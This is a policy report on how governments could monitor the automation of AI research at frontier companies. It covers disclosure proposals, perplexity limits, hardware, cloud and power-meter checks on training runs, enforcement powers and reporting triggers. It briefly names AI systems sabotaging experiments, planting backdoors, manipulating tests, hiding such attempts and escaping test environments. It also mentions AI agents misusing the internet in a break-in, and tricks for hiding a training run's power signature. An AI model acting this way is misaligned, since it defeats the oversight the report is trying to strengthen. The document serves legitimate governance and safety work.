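| Use of compute | Operations spent on training, experiments, evaluation, AI agents working inside the company, and customers | Companies may sort the same work into different categories |
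| Capital share | Compute costs as a percentage of all research and development spending | One large training run or a rise in chip prices increases it |
| Compute efficiency | The yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed test score | It doesn't reveal the highest score a model can reach |
| High-stakes decisions | Staff answers about AI's part in decisions such as launching a training run | Staff may understate AI's part to protect their reputations |
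| Permission list | What AI systems may do, and what human approval each action needs | The approval may be a formality |
| Subversion incidents | Attempts by AI systems to sabotage experiments, plant backdoors or manipulate test results | Systems may hide their attempts |

The measures are much more informative together. If a company spends $3 billion on research compute and $1 billion on staff and everything else, its capital share is 75%. If its compute spending rises to $9 billion the next year and the rest stays the same, the share rises to 90%. AI agents may have taken over work from people, or the company may have paid for one very large training run. The breakdown of compute would help distinguish these explanations, because only the first requires a large rise in the compute that internal agents use.

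The survey on high-stakes decisions would ask whether AI proposed the options, supplied the analysis or made a recommendation that people adopted with little change. It would also ask how people supervised the AI. Companies could build the questions into the approval process for each training run, so that staff answered while they still remembered the decision.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* recommends that governments develop ways to receive the most sensitive measures confidentially, possibly as totals for the whole industry. Totals would protect trade secrets but be of little use for a trigger. If AI did 60% of the research at one company and 10% at each of four others of the same size, the industry figure would be 20%, and officials could not tell from it that one company was far ahead.

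Many of the measures also lag, since they record automation that has already happened. A company might automate almost all of its research and see little speedup because people still had to choose the direction. Automating that last task could speed up all of the research but barely change the reported figures.

### The figures companies have published

Anthropic reported that AI systems completed 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, up from 1% in March. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary of the paper by Chan and colleagues, says these figures count work done with only high-level supervision.

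Anthropic also reported that AI systems wrote more than 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. The two figures are compatible, because writing code is only part of research and an engineer may supervise an AI system closely while it writes. But a company required by law to report only "the share of research done by AI" might give either figure.

OpenAI has reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. If the two kinds of workday were equivalent, agents would be doing about 76% of the work, nearly three times Anthropic's figure. This doesn't show that OpenAI is further ahead, because Anthropic's figure excludes work that people supervised closely, which OpenAI's ratio could include.

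The ratio also depends on what counts as an agent's workday. If an agent takes ten minutes to finish a task that would take a person eight hours, the company could count that as one workday or as one forty-eighth of a workday. A monitor would have to set a single definition for all companies before it could compare their ratios.

With a common definition, the ratio of AI work to human work would be more informative than a percentage as automation nears completion. A rise in AI's share of the work from 95% to 99% looks small, but it cuts the human share to a fifth of what it was and raises the ratio from 19 to 99.

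It is less clear whether automation has made AI improve faster. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a report from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) found conflicting evidence. Anthropic's tests suggested that its Mythos models had started a new, faster trend, but Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speedup as of August. That result is four months old and may be out of date, since Anthropic's share of automated work had risen from 1% to 26% in only five months.

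These figures are also voluntary, so each company chooses what to publish. Google has said that AI plays some part in almost all of its coding, technical design and research ideas, which is too vague to compare with the other two companies' figures.

### Three proposals for reporting

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, April 2025) proposed that developers quickly tell their home governments about potentially catastrophic risks from automated research. By July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "pace" automated AI development. Three detailed proposals for what companies should disclose followed in August and September.

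| Proposal | What would be compulsory | Who would receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Institute for Progress | Disclosures about risk management, incidents and how models should behave; companies would share automation trends voluntarily | The public, for the automation trends |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Quarterly filings on automated research, plus prompt notice of major changes | A federal regulator, in confidence, with some public summaries |
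| Chan and colleagues | Standard figures on automated research, if policymakers decide to require them | Governments and outside auditors |

#### The Institute for Progress

The first two of Fist and colleagues' 23 recommendations concern transparency. The first is for companies and industry bodies to publish information about automation trends. The second is for Congress to legislate transparency about how companies manage the risks of automated research, along with incident reporting and whistleblower protections.

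This division reflects their criteria for choosing policies. They want measures that will be useful even if the risks turn out to be small, and that don't create a regulator somebody is likely to misuse. Publication also lets outside researchers check the reasoning. But *Measuring AI R&D Automation* rates the breakdown of compute as highly sensitive, so companies are unlikely to publish one of the figures a monitor most needs.

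#### Americans for Responsible Innovation

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, proposes requiring AI developers to report figures on the automation of their research. Under its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (August 2026), developers would report every quarter, and within four business days of discovering a material change. The proposal borrows from the rules for public companies, which file quarterly accounts and announce major events between them.

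If a developer discovered on Thursday, August 20, that agents had taken over most of its experiments, its notice would be due by Wednesday, August 26.

ARI would base the filings on figures that an auditor can check, such as the share of compute used for autonomous work. Companies' own estimates, such as the researcher hours that AI replaced, would only supplement these figures. Each filing would also give the share of AI output that a person examined and assess whether people had the time, information and power to intervene. The regulator would publish combined figures, and no company would face a penalty merely for a truthful disclosure.

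ARI would cover developers that have trained or started training a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. It defines deployment to include internal use, which would close the gap in the state laws.

Its main weakness is the word "material". The automated share of Anthropic's work rose by an average of five percentage points a month between March and August. A company in that position might reasonably conclude that no single month's change was material, and the regulator would learn of the rise only from the quarterly filings. The rule should specify how large a rise triggers notice, for example by requiring notice whenever autonomous work's share of research compute has risen by another five percentage points.

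ARI was still promoting the idea in October. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes an ARI framework that would give the federal government more insight into AI's role in developing new models. The Super Intelligence Force was then deciding how the government should deal with developers.

Other groups want more than reporting. In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and organizations as different as Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies asked for mandatory, independent audits and more examination of models before companies deploy them, whether internally or externally.

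#### The 22 researchers

Chan and colleagues are more cautious than ARI about making reporting mandatory. They advise policymakers to "consider requiring" standard reports and to fund outside organizations that can do their own measurements. The reports would cover how automated the research is, how fast AI is improving, how people supervise internal systems and what has gone wrong. They would also explain how the company decides to use an internal model more widely. That explanation would help a monitor judge a risk before it grows.

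They suggest the government could also require independent evaluations before internal deployment, or place outside auditors in some companies. Anthropic and OpenAI already have embedded evaluators, but under voluntary agreements.

The strictest duties would apply to companies whose models are best at AI research, or pass some threshold of ability at it. This could cover a company that used a modest training run to build a model that excels at AI research. ARI's compute threshold would miss such a company. But officials would have to test the model or trust the company's tests to know whether the duties applied.

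The three proposals also differ in what would happen after a bad report. Fist and colleagues suggest that policymakers decide in advance which automated research is too dangerous and set thresholds for it. Once a company passed a threshold, it would have incentives to shift chips and staff to safety research or to deploying existing AI more widely. ARI would let senior officials order a temporary halt in an emergency, even to internal use, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it.

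### The dispute over perplexity

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Pachocki, also of OpenAI, suggested using perplexity, a number that measures how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

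To calculate perplexity, a tester runs a passage through the model and records the probability it gave to each token that actually came next:

perplexity = 1 ÷ the geometric mean of those probabilities

If the model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. The model predicts as well as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit on ability would set a minimum perplexity.

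This approach is attractive for a monitor because the test is cheap and a developer can run it during pretraining, before anyone uses the model for research. Developers can also predict the result of a large run fairly well from smaller ones, so they could warn officials before starting a run that would exceed the limit.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, who led influential 2020 research on how predictably models improve with compute, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push developers toward more reinforcement learning.

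The last two objections are the most serious for a monitor. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for completing tasks, so it can make the model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A developer close to the limit could therefore keep improving its model without exceeding the limit. A developer might also find it easy to game the test by adjusting a finished model to be less confident in its predictions, which would worsen its perplexity but leave most of its abilities intact.

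Kaplan's case against using perplexity as the only limit is strong, but it is a much weaker case against including perplexity in a report. Anthropic published its figures within four days of the proposal, so the burden of reporting seems small. If perplexity began to fall faster than the growth in compute could explain, that would also be evidence that research was speeding up.

### Measures that could carry a trigger

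Companies have already set some thresholds for automated research. According to *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI could compress two years of progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one year. OpenAI's policy sets one at a model that helps every researcher as much as a skilled mid-career engineer assigned to assist them would.

Both thresholds describe something worth worrying about, but a monitor could not observe either directly. Anthropic's requires estimating how fast research is going compared with an earlier period, and OpenAI's requires comparing a model with an imaginary assistant. Each company would make its own judgment and would have a commercial reason to decide that it was still below the threshold.

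A change in permissions would be easier to observe. Suppose a company decides to let its agents start training runs above 10^25 operations without human approval. The company makes that decision on a particular day and changes its access controls before the agents start a run, so a rule could require it to notify the monitor a week before the new permission takes effect. This looks like the most promising trigger because it avoids the delay that affects most of the other measures.

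Companies could keep requiring human approval without having people review the work carefully. If 20 people working eight-hour days had to approve 10,000 changes made by agents each day, they would have less than a minute for each change. If they spent 15 minutes on each, they could review only 640, or 6.4%. ARI's figure for the share of output that people examine would show this problem if companies counted only reviews of a minimum length or depth. A second trigger could therefore apply when the share of high-stakes work that gets a real review fell below an agreed level.

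A third trigger could be the share of research compute that internal agents use. Companies already track their compute closely for planning and billing, so an auditor would have records to check. But the threshold would need regular revision, because more efficient agents could do the same work with less compute.

A single serious attempt by an AI system to sabotage its successor's training should prompt an immediate report. A trigger based on the number of detected attempts would work badly because the companies with the best monitoring would reach it first.

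Survey answers and self-reported percentages are better used as background than as triggers for review. If passing 50% automation triggered an emergency review, a company at 49% could stay below the threshold by describing its supervision as close instead of high-level, and an outsider would find it hard to prove otherwise.

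## Checking reports and compelling answers

Suppose a developer reports a training run of 9×10^25 operations, just below the 10^26 threshold. The run could have been larger than reported, or the report could be accurate but the developer might have carried out a second, unreported run. To catch a false report, a monitor needs independent evidence about that run. A missing report is harder to catch, because the monitor has to account for all of the developer's chips before it can rule out an undeclared run.

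### Logs kept by the hardware

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a system for catching both false reports and unreported training runs. Each AI chip's firmware, its built-in control software, would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights held in the chip's memory. The developer would keep a transcript of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would pick chips at random, match each snapshot to a transcript and rerun part of the training to confirm that the transcript produces those weights. Governments would track chips from the factory so that a company couldn't hide some from inspectors.

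Inspectors could use a small sample of chips. If an undeclared run used a tenth of a company's chips, a random sample of 44 would include at least one chip from the run 99% of the time, because 0.9^44 is about 0.01. If the run used 1% of the chips, inspectors would need to sample 459 for the same chance of catching one.

Shavit's system remains a proposal, and its design left technical problems unsolved. By 2023, companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features the system requires.

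Petrie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, suggest that secure hardware could issue a receipt for each job. If a data center could perform 10^27 operations in a quarter, and its receipts showed 9.5×10^26 spent on other work, at most 5×10^25 would remain for a secret training run. This method, called compute accounting, is one of the few ways to show that a training run did not happen.

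Even an honest report of the operations used in a training run can differ from the number the chips performed. The usual formula counts six operations per parameter for each token. To save memory, developers often make the chips repeat part of the calculation, which can raise the count to eight. A run reported as 9×10^25 operations might therefore have taken 1.2×10^26 on the chips. A dishonest company could use the same explanation to hide 3×10^25 operations of other work, so a reporting rule should specify which count to report.

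*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording data on the cable that connects a cluster to the outside world, rather than on the chips. A record of what enters and leaves would help a monitor check a company's account of that cluster, but not find a cluster the company never mentioned.

### Cloud providers' records

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) concludes that companies that rent out chips can probably use the billing and basic technical data they already have to distinguish large-scale training from running a model for users, and to estimate how much compute a job used. They can't tell what data a customer trained on, or whether the customer ran the pathogen test, without seeing the customer's code and data.

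A bill alone gives only a rough estimate of the computation used. At the H100's peak 8-bit speed, 30 million chip-hours come to 8.5×10^25 operations at 40% utilisation and 1.07×10^26 at 50%. With the same bill, a report that a run stayed below the threshold could therefore be true or false. The provider's technical data on how heavily the chips were used would narrow the range.

These records already exist, so they are the most practical check on a false report. The 2023 US order would have used them only for foreign customers, and Heim and colleagues wanted to include American customers. But a cloud provider's records are weak evidence when the provider is also the developer, as Google is, or a major investor in its customer.

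### Counting chips and finding buildings

Sales records can show how many chips might be missing. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's data, which link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Another 1.1 million are attributed to China, and about 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further tracing to leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. If a tenth of those were H100s in one cluster, they could perform 10^26 operations in about 15 days at 40% utilisation.

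Satellites can find the larger data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten put the lower limit for detection at about 10 megawatts, enough for 10,000 H100s. A site of that size needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same chillers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-meter container. The limit is based on one analysis, in which an image classifier found every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Sites would be harder to find if their operators tried to hide them.

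Electricity records have a similar weakness, because cryptocurrency mines draw power steadily day and night, just as data centers do. US officials have identified 137 such mines.

### From power draw to compute

A monitor that knows how much power a site uses can put an upper bound on the training done there. Suppose the meter at a data center shows an average of 100 megawatts for 90 days, or 7.78 million seconds. The calculation below uses Nvidia's GB200 chip. Epoch AI estimates that each GB200 needs 2,090 watts, including its share of the other computing equipment, and is 2.53 times as fast as an H100, which peaks at 1.979×10^15 8-bit operations a second.

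| Step | Likely figure | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Average power at the meter | 100 MW | 100 MW |
| Total power ÷ power for computing | 1.2 | 1.0, meaning no cooling or losses |
| Power for computing | 83 MW | 100 MW |
| GB200 chips at rated power | 39,900 | 47,800 |
| Combined peak speed, operations a second | 2.0×10^20 | 2.4×10^20 |
| Utilisation | 40% | 100% |
| Operations in 90 days | 6.2×10^26 | 1.9×10^27 |

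In both columns, every chip is assumed to work on one model for the full 90 days, use 8-bit arithmetic and draw its rated power. Chips that perform more operations per watt, or arithmetic at lower precision, would raise both results. If the site had only H100s, the likely figure would fall to 3.5×10^26.

The reported run of 9×10^25 operations would account for about 15% of the likely total. The remaining 85% could be ordinary customer use, so the gap doesn't prove that the company lied, but the monitor now knows how much computing to ask about.

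The upper bound is more useful for ruling sites out. Under these assumptions, a site that averages less than 5 megawatts can't reach 10^26 operations in 90 days. On the likely figures, a site would need about 16 megawatts to do so, which makes it large enough for satellites to find. A run at the EU's threshold of 10^25 would need only 1.6 megawatts, and satellites would probably miss a site that small. A developer could also split a larger run among several small sites.

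Without a meter, the monitor would have to estimate the power from outside. Epoch AI's *Methodology* says that about 80% of its estimates of power for computing should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. An error of up to that factor would widen the likely figure to a range of 4.4×10^26 to 8.7×10^26. Cooling equipment also shows only how much power a site can use, which may be much more than it is using.

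Comparing independent estimates can reveal mistakes in them. Epoch AI calculated OpenAI's computing capacity at the end of 2025 from its disclosed power use and again from its reported cloud spending. The results were 1.74 million and 1.64 million H100-equivalents, a difference of 6%. For the end of 2024, the estimate from spending was about a third higher than the one from power use. A monitor could reasonably use such estimates to question a company's report that was off by a factor of three, but not one that was off by 20%.

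#### Recognizing training by its rhythm

A total doesn't show whether the chips were training a model or serving customers. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) try to distinguish the two by the rhythm of the site's power use. During a large training run, the chips calculate together and then exchange results, about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular pattern. Their method follows this pattern even as its speed drifts.

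In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of five-minute periods of training and wrongly flagged 1% of periods without a main training run. A day has 288 five-minute periods, so a 1% error rate would produce about three false alarms daily. The method therefore combines evidence from many periods before anyone makes an accusation. The meter has to take at least two readings a second.

Kimpson and colleagues also tested eight ways to hide the pattern. The most effective, varying the amount of work in each training step, hid up to 73% of the five-minute periods. Over a full day, the detection method still caught 87% of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of about one in a thousand. When they used the same trick to train a small model, it needed 93% more compute to reach the same result.

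The method is promising because a monitor could clamp its own meter to the power cable without having to trust the company's hardware or staff. But the power data came entirely from a simulation, and nobody has tried the method on a real data center. Some innocent work, such as running a model through a large batch of test questions, might produce a similar pattern of power use.

### Auditors and employees

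None of these instruments can show that a company left an alarming test result out of its report. An auditor can check the report against the company's records, such as the raw answers, the bills and the cluster's job schedule, but those records may be incomplete. Auditors could do this work today if companies gave them access, and Illinois will require audits from 2028.

Employees may know about events that the records omit, such as a second run or a test that managers canceled after seeing the early results. They can also be wrong or know only part of what happened, so a monitor should treat a tip as a reason to demand documents. One of OpenAI's teams saw agents misusing the internet weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, and calling an official then could have been more useful than any satellite image.

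SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for warning the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to the person who used it.

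The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who found an undeclared run while fixing a network fault might not qualify. California's general whistleblower law would protect the engineer if they reported a suspected violation, but the Hugging Face case showed that an event can be dangerous without being illegal.

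Before SB 53 passed, the AI Whistleblower Initiative's *AI Whistleblower Recommendations in CA's Working Group Report* praised the state's expert advisers for raising whistleblower protection but said their proposals fell short of international best practice. The EU's whistleblower directive, for example, also protects contractors, former staff and job applicants. It has covered violations of the AI Act since August 2026 but is of limited use to the many frontier researchers who work in California.

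In May 2025, US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would protect both employees and contractors nationwide. They could report a serious danger even if the company had broken no law, and workers who suffered retaliation could win reinstatement and double back pay. Fist and colleagues were still asking Congress for whistleblower protections in 2026.

### Powers to demand answers

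When the evidence doesn't match a report, the monitor has to be able to make the company explain. The European Commission is best equipped to do this. Article 91 of the AI Act lets it demand a developer's documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the AI Office test the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The office can also test a model to investigate a systemic risk, such as one its scientific panel has warned about.

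The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August 10, lets officials ask for access to a model's weights, its source code and the machines that host it, as well as every kind of access the company gives its own employees. They can also require the company to turn off logs of what the testers do. This matters for the pathogen test, because a developer that saw the questions in the logs could train its model to fail them.

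The rules on experts may be awkward in practice. The Commission must consider whether an expert has had a contract with any AI developer in at least the previous 12 months, but METR and Apollo Research know frontier models well partly because they work with the companies that make them.

Before fining a developer, the Commission must give it at least 21 days to respond to the preliminary findings. In an emergency, the Commission can act sooner, including by keeping a model off the market, if the developer appears to have broken the Act. The articles don't mention powers to search offices or question staff under oath.

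| Power | What it can do | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| EU: Articles 91 and 92 | Obtain documents, other information and access to models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California: SB 53 | Let the attorney general sue over missing reports, false statements and broken frameworks | $1 million per violation |
| New York: RAISE Act, from 2027 | Let the attorney general sue over violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
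| US: Defense Production Act, section 705 | Obtain records, inspections and sworn testimony | $10,000, a year in prison, or both |
| US: false statements offense | Punish lies to the federal government | Normally five years in prison, plus a fine |

Article 101 sets the EU fines, which also apply to incomplete or misleading answers. A developer with €20 billion in annual turnover could owe €600 million. California's maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which a company with $20 billion in revenue earns in about 26 minutes. Several violations would cost more, and a public lawsuit would be embarrassing, but a company could easily decide that hiding a bad result was worth the risk. SB 53's fines also apply only to large developers, so a frontier developer with $400 million in revenue has to report critical safety incidents but faces no fine under the law for hiding one.

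California's Office of Emergency Services receives the reports, but SB 53 gives it no specific power to demand the records behind them. The attorney general can subpoena documents during an investigation. If officials in the emergency office doubt a report, they therefore have to persuade the attorney general to investigate.

The federal offense of making false statements is broader than any of the AI laws. It covers anyone who knowingly and willfully tells the federal government something false that matters to its work, even when not under oath. An executive who lied to CAISI about a pathogen test could go to prison, even though the company talks to CAISI voluntarily.

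Staying silent is much safer for the company than lying, because concealment is generally a crime under this law only if there was a duty to disclose. A federal reporting rule could close that gap by requiring an executive to sign a statement each quarter that the company has reported every covered run and incident. The company could then hide a run only by lying, which prosecutors could charge as a crime. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal included a similar requirement for companies with nothing new to report.

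The Trump administration has relied more on threats. In The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*, the official building the government's early-warning system said he would use export controls and other executive powers against uncooperative companies. This threat may get answers from companies that fear losing sales, but it doesn't specify which questions they have to answer.

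### Objections to collecting the information

#### Trade secrets and spies

Developers worry that reports will expose their methods to rivals. Governments already handle secrets of this kind, such as drug makers' manufacturing processes. A US federal employee who leaks a company's trade secrets can lose their job and spend up to a year in prison. SB 53 exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from California's public records law. In the EU, outside experts must keep what they learn confidential.

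Theft is a harder problem. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had broken into the systems of its personnel office and stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people. A central store of AI test results would also be an attractive target.

A monitor can reduce the damage by leaving the most sensitive records with the company, as the Commerce Department could have done under section 705. Some technical checks also avoid copying secrets. Under Shavit's system, the company would give inspectors a hash of each training transcript. A hash is a short code that identifies a file without revealing its contents. A power meter reveals even less about how a model works.

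#### Compelled speech

Under the First Amendment, courts are most tolerant of compelled speech when a law requires purely factual, uncontroversial information about a company's own products or services. In December 2025, xAI sued California over a different law, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI argued that the law compelled speech and took trade secrets.

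Keeping reports confidential gives a reporting requirement only limited protection from First Amendment challenges. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked a California requirement that online services assess whether they might expose children to harmful material. The state pointed out that the assessments were confidential, but the court held that the First Amendment could still apply.

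That law asked companies for opinions about which lawful speech might harm children. The number of operations in a training run and a model's score on a fixed test are facts. A duty to report them looks much safer than a duty to write an essay on the disputed question of whether AI might escape human control. A monitor should therefore ask first for numbers, dates and raw results, which are also the easiest things to check.

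#### Staff

A monitor also needs people who can understand what it receives. Suppose it covers 30 new models a year, and each takes one person four weeks to review on paper and 30 weeks to test. At 45 working weeks a year, the monitor would need about three people for paper reviews and about 20 for testing. That is a small staff for a government, but AI companies can pay these specialists far more.

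The AI Office can save some of that work by requesting documents before testing models, the sequence that Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes. A monitor without enough specialists to test every model could test mainly those whose reports conflict with power or cloud records, plus a few others chosen at random so that no company can count on being ignored.

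## What a monitor must be entitled to before it can own triggers

A monitor with good instruments and enough specialists can still fail if information reaches it too late. The information it must be entitled to therefore depends on how much time it has.

### The delay condition

A trigger works only if:

reporting delay + review time + decision time ≤ time left

The time left runs from when the condition arises until the event that the response should precede. The reporting delay runs from the same moment until the monitor has the facts. Officials then need time to interpret the facts, and more time to decide on the response and start it.

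The 29-day training run described earlier shows how demanding this is. The cluster starts on May 1, passes the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations on day 3 and reaches 10^26 on day 29. The monitor wants to examine the developer's security and test plans before the run ends, because after that someone could use or steal the full-strength model. If the review takes seven days and the decision three, the monitor needs the plans by day 19.

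| How the monitor hears | When | Time left before the run ends | Early enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly report on past activity | Day 75 (July 15) | None; the run ended 46 days earlier | No |
| Six-month look-ahead, run planned by April 15 | 16 days before the start | 45 days | Yes |
| Six-month look-ahead, run decided on April 20 | Day 75 | None | No |
| EU notice, 14 days after the run passes 10^25 | Day 17 | 12 days | Yes, by two days |
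| Government access 30 days before release to partners | Day 59, if the release is 60 days after the run | None; the run ended 30 days earlier | No |

A report on past activity is nearly useless for this trigger. If it is due 15 days after the quarter ends, it arrives by day 19 of a run only if the run began in the last five days of the quarter. About one run in 18 would meet that condition if start dates were spread evenly.

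The look-ahead in the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal, printed in the Federal Register, does much better, but the developer would have had 30 days to answer follow-up questions. To get answers by day 19, officials would have had to send their questions by April 20, five days after the notice.

The EU notice is due no later than day 17, and sooner if the developer knew in advance that the run would pass 10^25.

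As designed, the federal access scheme of June 2026 gives officials access too late. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) notes that developers may also consult the government about whether a model still under development qualifies. That could give officials information during training, but only if the developer chooses to ask.

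Faster hardware makes it harder for reports to arrive in time for the monitor to act. The largest known data center could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about two days, so an EU notice sent two weeks after the run passed 10^25 would arrive about 12 days after the run had finished. If review and decision take ten days, any report sent during a two-day run comes too late, and the monitor would need notice at least eight days before the run starts.

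Other triggers allow more time. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* calls it "adaptation lag" when safety and governance measures fall behind rapidly changing capabilities. It argues that society's defenses depend on the time between a company telling the government about a dangerous capability and that capability reaching malicious or careless users. For hacking, open models have trailed the best closed ones by six to seven months. If biology followed the same pattern, a company that reported a pathogen result after 73 days, as California's schedule might allow, would have used more than a third of the time available to prepare.

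### How nuclear inspectors set their deadlines

The IAEA has to notice missing nuclear material before a government can turn it into a weapon, so it estimates how long the conversion would take. The IAEA's safeguards glossary lists about 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal, one to three months for the same materials in used reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. The time allowed for detection should roughly match the conversion time, as the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains. The IAEA may accept a longer detection time in a country where it has concluded that there is no undeclared material.

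Inspectors therefore check metal much more often than low-enriched uranium. Disclosure rules for AI should vary in the same way. A quarterly list of chip orders is enough when a data center takes two years to build, but a dangerous result from a model staff already use should reach officials within days.

The IAEA hasn't always met its own standard. It has traditionally aimed to detect a loss of unused plutonium or highly enriched uranium within one month, which is three or four times as long as it takes to convert the metal into weapon components.

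#### Declaring a plant before building it

The IAEA's 1976 rule normally required governments to report a new nuclear plant at least 180 days before it first received nuclear material. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2009), this left inspectors too little time to prepare, so the IAEA changed the rule in the early 1990s. Governments now have to declare a plant as soon as they decide to build it.

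Iran agreed to the new rule in February 2003, shortly after the discovery of its secret enrichment plant at Natanz. In March 2007 it announced a return to the old one. In September 2009 it told the IAEA that it was building another enrichment plant at Fordow. Iran said construction had started in the second half of 2007, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009), so the notice was about two years late under the new rule. But the old rule set the deadline by a different event, and under it the notice was early. Iran planned to open the plant in 2011, so notice would not have been due until about the middle of 2010 at the earliest.

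Inspectors visited Fordow five weeks after the letter and found a plant designed for about 3,000 centrifuges, with none yet installed. They compared Iran's account with satellite images, which showed construction at the site from 2002 to 2004 and again from 2006. They also asked to see the project manager and the original drawings. The IAEA said the declaration reduced its confidence that Iran had no other undeclared plants. A monitor that learns of one training run late should trust the developer's other filings less.

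For AI, the equivalent of the decision to build is when a company commits chips or money to a training run. It is the only event that reliably comes early enough, because a run can take less time than the review.

### Four triggers

What the monitor should be entitled to also depends on what it has promised to do. These four triggers cover most of the dangers discussed so far, and a modest public body could carry out the response to each.

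| Trigger | Agreed response | Event the response should precede | What it depends on most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run size: a developer commits to a run above 10^26 operations | Review of its security and test plans | The end of the run | Notice of planned runs, updates, means of checking |
| Weapons-related capability: a model without safeguards can guide a novice through making a pathogen | Emergency review | Wider use inside the company, or release | Test results, follow-up questions, freedom to warn |
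| Research automation: AI agents gain permission to start runs above 10^25 operations without human approval | Review of human oversight | The day the permission takes effect | Notice of internal deployment, follow-up questions, means of checking |
| Loss of control: a model escapes its test environment or enters a real system without authorization | Review of the cause, with similar tests paused | The next escape | Reports of incidents and near misses, follow-up questions, freedom to warn |

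### The minimum list

To own all four triggers, a monitor needs eight entitlements that the company cannot withdraw. If any entitlement is missing, at least one trigger fails.

#### Before and during training

Without notice of planned runs, the run-size trigger fails for any run that ends before the next report. Two weeks' notice would be enough even for a two-day run. The notice could be short, listing the expected number of operations, the start date, the location of the chips and the tests the company plans to carry out.

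The monitor also needs updates during training, because plans change. A developer might plan a run of 8×10^25 operations, which would take the cluster in the example about 23 days. If the model is improving quickly, the developer might add ten days and finish at about 1.15×10^26. The original notice would have been honest, but the run would have crossed the threshold without the monitor knowing. An update is therefore due when the developer decides to extend the run, and another if an early version of the model shows a dangerous ability.

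#### What the model can do and who uses it

The weapons trigger depends on test results. A company might find on August 20 that its model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, and plan to open the model to all its researchers 14 days later, on September 3. Review and decision take ten days, so the report has to arrive within four. The House bill that PYMNTS described would allow seven, so the report could arrive three days too late.

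The monitor should be able to require specific tests, because a right to see results is of little use if the company never runs the test. A company that hasn't yet run a required test should have to say so.

For the research-automation trigger, the monitor has to know about models that the company uses only internally. Because internal use lacks what *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* calls "natural checkpoints", a law has to set dates. They could be the first day anyone outside the team that trains and tests the model can use it, and any later day the company gives it new permissions. Charnock and colleagues sort the information worth disclosing into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. Usage matters most for this trigger because it would include what the agents are allowed to do.

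*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* offers another definition, under which agents have automated most of a company's research when losing them would reduce productivity more than laying off half its software engineers and researchers. No official could observe whether that was true, whereas a change in permissions leaves a dated record. The paper also presents its thresholds as communication tools and says they are not triggers for action.

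If companies don't have to report near misses, the loss-of-control trigger goes off only after someone gets hurt. In the Hugging Face case, even California's 15-day deadline would have left enough time to review the agents' first misbehavior and decide what to do, but the law defined incidents too narrowly to cover it.

#### Questions, checks and warnings

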